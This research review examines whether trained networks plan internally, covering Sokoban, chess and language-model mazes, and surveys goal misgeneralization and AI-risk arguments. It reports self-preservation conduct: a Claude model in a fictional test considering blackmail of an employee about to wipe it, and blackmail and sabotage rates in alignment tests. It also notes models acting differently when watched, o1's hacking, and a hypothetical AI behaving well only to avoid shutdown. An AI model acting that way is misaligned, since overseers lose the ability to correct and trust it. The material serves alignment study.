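The top two scores are weak evidence of planning, since almost any network that picks a move must hold that move just before it acts. The box channels' score is stronger evidence because these channels hold moves that are still far off. It is only slightly better than the box probe's score, and the two margins of error overlap. The probe's score is also its best case, since it succeeded 49.3 percent of the time when averaged over all alternative moves. The worker's channels score lower partly because they have no effect while the worker is pushing a box.

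The team also used its understanding of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network had trained only on small boards, and on a 40-by-40 board its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends could meet. The team strengthened the weights that extend and maintain routes, and the network then solved the board. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 made the plan loop. The team also had to replace the network's final stage with a small probe, because the original accepts only 10-by-10 boards. The repair still strongly supports the team's explanation of the mechanism, because it followed from that explanation.

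Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights. Most of them also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. These similarities make it unlikely that the first network's method was a fluke, although the comparison covered only the channels and weights and did not repeat the editing experiments.

The winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues likewise found that readable plans and the benefit from thinking time emerged together within the first 50 million steps. Gradient descent built a planner early in this network's training, perhaps because a route that reaches one square further is already slightly more useful. This weakens one argument against learned search, that gradient descent can't easily build a planner in small useful steps.

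### Whether the Sokoban network is an inner optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that agent-like mesa-optimizers exist. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post from FAR AI, the safety organization where they did the research, had already called the network a mesa-optimizer and said the field had lacked a clear-cut example "Until now". That was premature, because the paper it announced reported no evidence that the network compared plans and leaned toward the view that it didn't search.

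The later analysis removes much of that doubt. Partial routes do exist side by side in the channels, negative activation eliminates those that fail, and the winner-takes-all weights select among the rest. An appendix to the 2025 paper lists four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions lead to, a rule for which options to explore, and a value function for choosing among them. The network clearly has something like the first three for the route of a single box.

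The researchers understand less about how the network coordinates several boxes. The worker sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves steps, but they can't explain how or when the network switches between boxes. They also found that moving the worker by one square or slightly changing an obstacle could alter the plan for no apparent reason. The order in which boxes move often makes a Sokoban level hard, so an important part of the planning remains unexplained.

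The 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the case is most open to dispute on this point. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets, and the network uses such information to start and stop routes, but the researchers found nothing that scores a complete plan. In training, every step reduced the reward by 0.1. A planner with a faithful copy of the training objective would therefore score a long route lower than a short one, but the path channels don't record a route's length.

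The network nevertheless favors short routes, because they are finished sooner. Suppose that both ends of every route grow by one square per round. A route of six squares connects after three rounds, while one of ten squares needs five. By then, the shorter route has usually suppressed the longer one, so the network can favor it without comparing a number for each route.

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by giving a network two nearly complete routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one, because that route reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. On ordinary boards, this network would usually choose the same route as a planner that compares lengths, so observers could hardly have discovered the difference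 from its moves.

The lack of a stored length doesn't by itself disqualify the network. A maze-solving program that explores outward from the mouse one square at a time is a standard example of search, and it finds a shortest route even if it never records a distance. But that program does test whether it has reached the cheese. The closest equivalent in the Sokoban network is a route from a box meeting a route from a target. The target channels and the competition between routes arguably qualify as an "explicit objective" if the term only requires that some identifiable part of the computation ranks the candidates, but not if it requires a stored quantity that measures how good each plan is.

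The researchers' descriptions reflect this ambiguity. The paper compares the path channels to a Q function, which estimates the future reward of each action, and then lists several differences. It later refers to the network's "learned value function". The slides for the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more accurately describe it as "sort of a value function".

The successful experiments also call for caution because they changed routes rather than goals. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change which target the worker would fill next by editing the activations that their probe associated with that choice, but this worked only 4.6 percent of the time on average and 13.2 percent in the best case. The network accepts targets anywhere on the board, much as a navigation program accepts any destination. Making it pursue something else, such as clearing boxes off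 the targets, would probably require changing its weights.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a small maze network as "technically a learned optimizer", but says that its range of goals is too limited to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network fits that description much better because it builds competing plans and discards bad ones. It is reasonable to call it a narrow inner optimizer whose objective is largely built into the way it searches. Researchers have not shown that it has a separate objective they could read and replace. There is also no evidence of an inner agent, since the path channels and the weights that extend them are distributed over all three layers.

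So Guez and colleagues were largely right in what they concluded from behavior, but their evidence could not distinguish a network that scores plans from one that develops several routes at once and takes the first one completed.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million weights, processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. Like the chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it had learned to predict the results of searches. The researchers asked whether it had also learned to look ahead by itself.

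The researchers selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning line, which consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move, and sometimes more. The researchers count every turn as a move, so the player's second turn is the "third move". The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations of the square where the piece will land.

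The main experiment replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position. The team chose alterations that greatly affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's, to avoid simple heuristics that both networks shared. In layer 10 of 15, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the team recorded the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons. In the same layer, this effect averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

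Information about the third move can also affect the network's choice of the first. An *attention head* is a component that passes information between items, in this case squares. One head often passed information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

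Other heads follow how particular pieces move, such as a knight's jumps. When the team blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the relevant piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses a piece's heads to work out what that piece could do after a future move. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

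Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network's choice of move depends on a representation of a later move. They don't establish that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games.

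*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects were weaker for more distant moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. Cruz also selected 609 positions with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. One would expect this if the network compares the two lines, so the result fills part of the gap left by the earlier study.

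But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that mattered most in the earlier study was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active when it didn't. The effects also depended on whether successive moves landed on the same square. This looks more like a set of look-ahead methods for different patterns than one general search procedure. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

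### Correct moves that the chess network discards

Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine what it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the chess network would play if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first partway through the network, but a different move ranked first at the end. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using criteria similar to those of the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

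Look-ahead still occurred in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection between the third and first moves again made the correct move less likely. About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

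Sandmann and colleagues then edited the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which they see as causal evidence that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. The result supports that interpretation but is not conclusive. In a broader set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34 percent of those that the original had not solved at *any* layer. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so an edit that makes the network play more aggressively will find some of them even where there was no correct answer to restore.

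Another result bears more directly on whether the network is an inner optimizer. Besides rating moves, the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. Choosing whichever of the two moves had the higher estimate would therefore have solved nearly all of these puzzles. The network contains both look-ahead and a readable measure of success, but its choice of move doesn't consistently follow that measure.

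Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the training objective as the cause. They ran the kind of tree search that produces the network's training data, and it put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the correct move. They think the preference for safety was sensible in most training games and carried over to rare positions where it was wrong. The chess network seems to combine look-ahead with competing heuristics, and either can determine the move.

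### What these networks show about others

The Sokoban and chess results show that a trained network can do more than react to the present situation. In both cases, training produced representations of future moves that help determine the next one, although no programmer had built a planner into the network. The results don't show how common this is, because researchers chose these games for the usefulness of planning in them. A network can't solve random Sokoban levels by memorization, and if it acts before working out a route, it can make mistakes that it can't undo. Mazes without loops are less demanding, and networks trained on them have learned simpler methods such as dead-end filling.

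The design of the Sokoban network also helps. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, so a route can grow from one square to the next. When Guez and colleagues replaced this grid with a memory that had no spatial layout, the network solved 74 percent of levels instead of 99 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs may learn different algorithms, even in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues, though, found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, and in a recurrent one that played a simplified Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

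Size is another obstacle to generalizing. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, and researchers still can't explain some of its choices after several years of work. The chess network is more than 80 times larger, and nobody has fully explained its look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, most of which are far larger and have no board where researchers could look for a plan.

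The method of looking for a plan in the activations and then editing it does carry over. The chess results show why researchers should also check how often the plan prevails over other influences. Failing to find search is weak evidence that a network doesn't search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism for choosing between plans in the Sokoban network. A year later, most of the same researchers found one by reading the network's channels and weights directly.

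## Evidence from language models

The Sokoban and chess networks choose their moves without writing anything down, so any search they perform must happen in their activations. A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, so a search may take place in the text even if no single pass through the network performs it.

### Search in written reasoning

The number of layers in a language model limits how many steps it can compute in sequence for each token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, has 24 layers. But the model adds each new token to its input, where the first layer of the next pass can use it. Over 100 tokens, a calculation could run through as many as 2,400 layers in sequence, as long as the model writes down the results it needs later.

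Each step of such a search can be very simple. Suppose a model solves a maze by labeling squares with their distance from the start. It might write that one square is three steps away, then that its neighbor is therefore four steps away, and much later that the finished route begins with a move up. The model explores the maze over many forward passes, using the text it has already written, rather than in any single pass. The proposal that language models are tables of shallow circuits did not rule this out.

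Some real transcripts look like searches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes a transcript from one of Anthropic's Claude models in a test with a fictional scenario. The model handles a company's email, which reveals that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. The model listed five options, including blackmailing Kyle, raising concerns about the rushed schedule, and complying. It chose to comply after going through what was wrong with the other options.

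This written deliberation contains options, predictions about some of them, and a standard for choosing, but it may not have determined the choice. The model could have settled on an answer early and then written a deliberation to fit it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that models' accounts of how they reached an answer are often misleading. Researchers can test whether the deliberation affects the choice by rewriting the assessment of one option and checking whether the choice changes, much as they edited plans in the Sokoban network.

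Whether such a search is "inside" the system depends on what counts as the system. The search is internal if the system includes both the model and the text it has written, but a single forward pass may contain no search. Including the text is more useful for predicting what an agent will do, because the agent acts only after the whole process has run.

The goal can also be in the text. A prompt in which the user asks the model to reach a certain square contains an explicit representation of the user's goal, which anyone can read and replace. However, a goal that the model acquired in training could influence which options it writes down and how it rates them without ever appearing in the text.

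Written reasoning often falls well short of a search. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes trial runs in mazes that were partly hidden from the model. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, both retraced their steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-OSS-20B wrote almost only about its next step and rarely mentioned its past moves.

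Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The absence of search in a model's text is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't search.

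### GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes

The main experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used mazes that GPT-OSS-20B could see in full. Each maze was a square grid of text symbols, with one token per cell. The prompt told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and the model reasoned briefly before each move. The researchers generated ten mazes for each combination of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. The model attempted each maze ten times.

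The researchers compared each of the model's moves with those of an optimal policy calculated with a standard search algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent in the smallest mazes to 78.7 percent in the largest. It was 100 percent in mazes with no interior walls and 66.6 percent in the densest mazes, which had no loops. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model's success didn't seem to depend on a preferred direction or corner.

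The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and finished the maze. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67.3 percent of the time.

They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Shard theory would predict such a context-dependent influence. But the prompt explained at length how keys open doors, even for mazes without a door, so it may have contributed to this influence.

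#### Reading the model's map and plans

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on activations from layers 7, 15 and 23, taken at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three before the answer. These tokens are part of the chat format and the same for every maze, so any information about the maze at those positions must have come from the model's processing of the earlier text.

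One set of probes received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 percent of the time across maze sizes, while a linear probe never exceeded 40 percent. The better probe found 83 to 99 percent of goal squares, but it also labeled several nearby squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the real goal even in the largest mazes. The model apparently had an approximate map of the maze, with the walls less clear than the positions of the agent and the goal.

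Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It output all ten at once, so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to work out the next. The results changed considerably once the model had reasoned:

| What the probes predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What a square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
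| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| Exact number of moves in the route | 15.7% correct | 18.9% correct |

The probe predicted the first four moves better from activations after reasoning than from those before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, although the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the surroundings toward the immediate choice of a move.

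Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 percent of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat. In an open grid, a probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and often be correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model represents the goal's rough direction than that it stores a route. Probes on the Sokoban network could decode plans much further ahead.

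However, the probes clearly missed some information. After reasoning, the model usually gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the probe identified that move only two thirds of the time. The model could therefore have had a longer plan that the probe also missed.

#### Moves that fit the wrong map

The decoded maps also helped the researchers interpret the model's mistakes, because a move can be wrong in the real maze but right according to an inaccurate map. The researchers calculated the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the model's mistakes were optimal on that map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

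This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 percent were optimal in the real maze, so among moves that were optimal on only one of the two, more fit the real maze. The decoded maps fit the moves better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates also give a move more ways to count as optimal.

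#### Whether the model uses the goal state

The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying activations from its processing of one maze into its processing of another. They used pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed it, but only at the tokens of the maze or at the token immediately before the answer. In other pairs, where the same move was optimal in both mazes, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts.

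They take this to mean that the relevant information is distributed across layers. The model might also have reread the goal's position from parts of its input that the edit hadn't affected. The successful edits reveal little about a goal representation, because replacing every layer at the maze's tokens is much like giving the model a different maze, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only transfer a decision the model has already made.

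GPT-OSS-20B clearly meets only the first of the four criteria for a goal representation. An observer can read the goal from its activations, but only approximately. The researchers tested for causal use but found no specific state that redirected the model when edited. They didn't test whether the model compares the outcomes of different moves. The goal is easy to replace in the prompt, but nobody has shown that it can be replaced inside the network while the rest keeps working.

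### Planning a rhyme

Language models show better evidence of planning within the network when they write poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a Claude model selects possible rhyme words before it writes the line that will end with one of them.

The researchers used a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with simpler parts trained to produce the same outputs with far fewer active units. Many of these units correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a particular word, and researchers can follow how one unit influences another. The conclusions apply to the original model only to the extent that the replacement works the same way.

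Friedman and Duede discuss a case in which a model favored "hat" as the last word of a couplet, but "cat" also influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment to one word that a person with an intention would have. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open.

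Whether or not this amounts to an intention, the model represented more than one candidate rhyme, and the candidates affected the words leading up to it. This goes further than the maze study, which did not show that any specific state affected the model's moves. The candidates resemble the competing routes in the Sokoban network. But representing candidates isn't enough for a search. The presence of "hat" and "cat" doesn't show that the model predicts how each line would turn out and picks the better one. The plan is also short. Williams cites effects on text at least ten tokens later, whereas an agent's task can take many thousands.

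Researchers have explained much less about the goals of the newest models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term effort to fully understand networks' mechanisms toward work that can help with safety sooner. This includes monitoring for misaligned behavior that doesn't show in a model's text, and investigating incidents such as attacks by Claude models on real computer systems. Such an investigation may show what influenced one decision without showing whether the model has a lasting objective.

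### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Another way to look for a unified objective is to train a model in one kind of situation and see how much its behavior changes in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues did this with older Claude models, using fictional tests in which a model could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

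Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this training text, about 85 million tokens.

Training the model to give advice produced a similar result with only 3 million tokens. In the training examples, the assistant helped a user think through an ethical dilemma but never had to act for itself. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader set of alignment tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though most of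 these texts looked nothing like the tests.

The same research also found signs that good behavior depended on context. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied more on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. Even after training on documents about Claude's principles, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

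In December 2026, Lindsey was less optimistic overall, saying that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But a researcher who looked only at the advice experiment might conclude that Claude has one set of values that applies everywhere, while one who looked only at the failures might infer a separate habit for each situation.

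A broad change in a model's behavior after training does not show that the model has an overall objective or that it performs search. The change could come from a new objective that the model uses in every situation, but it could also come from many separate heuristics that all depend on one shared piece of information, such as a description of how Claude behaves. If training changes that description, the model's behavior changes wherever those heuristics are active.

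When training changes a model's behavior in only some situations, the result is just as ambiguous. The model may have separate shards for different situations, and training may have altered only one of them. But a planner with a single stable objective could also learn that an action is unacceptable in one kind of test and pursue the same objective by other means elsewhere. A model that could recognize tests might behave well only in them.

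How far a change spreads also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could generalize to different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. The way a model generalizes therefore partly reflects its earlier training and isn't direct evidence of its internal design.

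To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find what the training changed inside the model. If they found a state that seemed to hold the new objective, they could reverse the change there and test the model in several unrelated situations. Even if its behavior reverted in all of them, they would still need to find out whether the state ranks possible actions or only supplies information to many separate rules. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their results.

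### Why interpreting internals needs behavioral tests

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model is the best way to start. Researchers often list the typical features of a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede argue that too many different states can pass this test.

One example is the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A builder might accept that a ladder is unsafe and not use it, without believing that it is unsafe, because a fall could cause serious injury. Both states can guide action, and a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones might respond to either. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend on the evidence, so researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the model does.

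Probing for goals raises a similar difficulty. A state that marks the goal square in one maze might represent "the place to reach", "the square with the letter G" or "the thing the prompt talks about most". In an ordinary maze, all three describe the same square, so a probe could succeed whichever one the state represents. Researchers could distinguish them by changing the letter, or by telling the model to avoid the marked square.

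Friedman and Duede recommend testing behavior across many contexts, including different training, prompts, tools and conversation histories. They draw on an argument by neuroscientists that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers have to observe birds flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. In another example, researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They didn't try the more local signals that prey produce, and discover how the fish filter them, until they had watched the fish catch prey.

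This is a good argument for using behavior to decide what to look for, but Friedman and Duede also think scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from behavior alone, while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. Behavior may be enough to decide whether a model is reliable at a familiar task, but it can't settle whether the model is an inner optimizer, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior in every context that researchers have tested. Friedman and Duede also mention that models may change their behavior when they detect that someone is observing them, which makes even a wide range of tests less conclusive.

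The useless key in the maze study shows how the two methods depend on each other. The researchers discovered the model's attraction to the key by watching where it went. If they had only probed for the goal square, they would have had no reason to look for a second attraction. But they can't tell from the model's moves whether it represented the key as something worth reaching or had a habit of moving toward keys. To find out, they would have to edit the key's apparent position inside the model, as others did with the cheese, and check whether the model compared the detour with the direct route.

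## Whether arguments about AI risk need an inner optimizer

Some safety researchers argue that if a capable AI system steers toward the wrong outcome, the serious harm that results hardly depends on whether the system contains a search process or a stored goal. Similarly, when researchers tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes and it went after a useless key, it wasted the same steps whether it represented the key as worth reaching or just had a habit of moving toward keys. Others reply that the predictions of several well-known arguments about AI risk hold only for certain mechanisms.

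### A lander that steers toward red ground

Matthew Barnett made the case for looking at behavior in a post on an AI safety forum. Barnett imagines a network that learns to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad between two flags. Every pad in training is red, so the network can earn its reward by following three rules about color:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent.
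- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 percent and the right one at 45 percent.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35 percent.

Suppose the craft then has a blue landing pad to its right and a red crater to its left. The rules move it left until it is directly above the crater, then lower it gently in. It steers as competently as ever, but to the wrong place. The network never compares landing sites, and none of its rules uses the flags. More information about the surroundings wouldn't help, because the network already locates the red ground correctly.

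A system with three rules is too simple to be dangerous, so Barnett also imagines a much more capable one with the same outer structure. It classifies its situation and calls a suitable subroutine, which might prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. Some of the subroutines may perform searches, but if the system calls the wrong subroutine, the error comes from the rules that selected it, not from a search with the wrong objective.

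Hubinger replied that this larger system is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, which fits the 2019 framework. Hubinger also thought that a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain" about this. Barnett found it unhelpful to call such a system an optimizer, and gave the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. That person maximizes *some* strange objective, but the instructions better describe what the person will do.

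Hubinger's description fits the larger system, whose subroutines rank routes or proofs, but not the lander, which ranks nothing. How much capability a system can have without search is an empirical question. The chess network that reached grandmaster strength with no search procedure around it is evidence that the limit is high, although it may look ahead internally. People can be dangerous, but Barnett also pointed out that they may not meet the 2019 definition, since presumably no part of the brain encodes a single objective for the rest to maximize.

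### Goal misgeneralization

Experimenters have mostly followed Barnett in defining the problem by behavior. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* when a system trained with correct feedback stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues made this definition precise using the method that rates a moving system as an "agent" or a "device". A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new situation but behaves more like an agent than a device. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability that a policy was an agent when it went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck.

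Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. But the *critic*, the part of the model that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

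The researchers could improve the agent without knowing the mechanism. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made later agents much more likely to pursue it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that learned to pursue the coin through further training on the changed levels, without any information about reward in those levels.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. They add that an inner optimizer could be a problem even if its objective were correct, because it might pursue that objective by unacceptable means.

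In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a model misgeneralizes if it can still do the intended task in a new situation but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. The model need not represent that goal. In one test, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

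Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer. This is a very loose use of the word "goal", since a habit of copying the examples explains the behavior just as well. They acknowledge that their framework can't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. The framework does show that a warning about unintended goals doesn't need a claim about search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives such a warning, and uses the coin example to argue that a system can acquire the wrong goal even if its designers specify the right one perfectly.

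### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "wanting"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, because the systems would want things incompatible with human survival. This argument also starts from behavior. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, meaning that it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles, and adapts when circumstances change. Such an AI may or may not have anything like human feelings.

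Another page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, describes a progression from thermostats, to wasps that follow fixed recipes, to animals that learn from experience and behave as though they want things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to move in the same direction, because persistence helps with almost any hard task. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they compare this with prehistoric people who pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe and left more descendants than those who lazed around. They also cite a computer security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model showed this kind of drive, although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

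*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, accepts that an AI determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context, from the targets of AI systems, which are narrow and depend on context. He notes that a language model does nothing until someone asks it a question. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent can now work for many hours after a single request.

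A chess program is a better counterexample because it overcomes the obstacles its opponent puts on the board but does nothing if the opponent knocks the board over. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires persistence that extends to situations no one has tested, such as an attempt to shut the system down. Past behavior alone can't establish that a system will persist in those situations, so their argument also depends on what training tends to build.

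### Staying coherent in unfamiliar situations

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that a system will keep pursuing the same outcome after its situation changes drastically, for example after it gains more power than it had in training. This requires whatever steers the system to keep working in the new situation.

A planner has a good chance of meeting this condition. Suppose a lander stores the goal of landing on red ground and can predict where each maneuver will take it. It can search for red ground if none is in view, and choose the easier patch to reach if there are two. But its predictions must still be accurate. On a moon with much stronger gravity, it might crash, and its goal would then be a poor guide to its behavior. A critic of the 2019 paper made this point against relying on the inner objective. A defender of the paper replied that knowing the mechanism at least indicates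 where to expect such failures.

Barnett's three rules fail sooner, because none of them applies when no red ground is in view, and two of them conflict when there are red patches on both sides. Such failures make heuristics less dangerous in one respect. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent system can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. But not every heuristic is fragile, since dead-end filling solved loop-free mazes far larger than any the network had trained on.

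Heuristics can also be harder to check than a planner. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user named Alice and her friends. During the pandemic it keeps booking them, even though Alice would rather meet by video. Training never included a pandemic, and training always leaves many other conditions fixed too. If a system's responses depended on 20 features, each present or absent, there would be 1,048,576 combinations to test. Someone who knew a planner's objective and world model could predict its choices in many of these cases without testing each one.

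### Behaving well as a means to another goal

Another argument is that a system might pursue the training objective only because doing so serves some other goal. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary, very knowledgeable AI systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal and can predict that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically in training, so any score based on that behavior would be the same for both.

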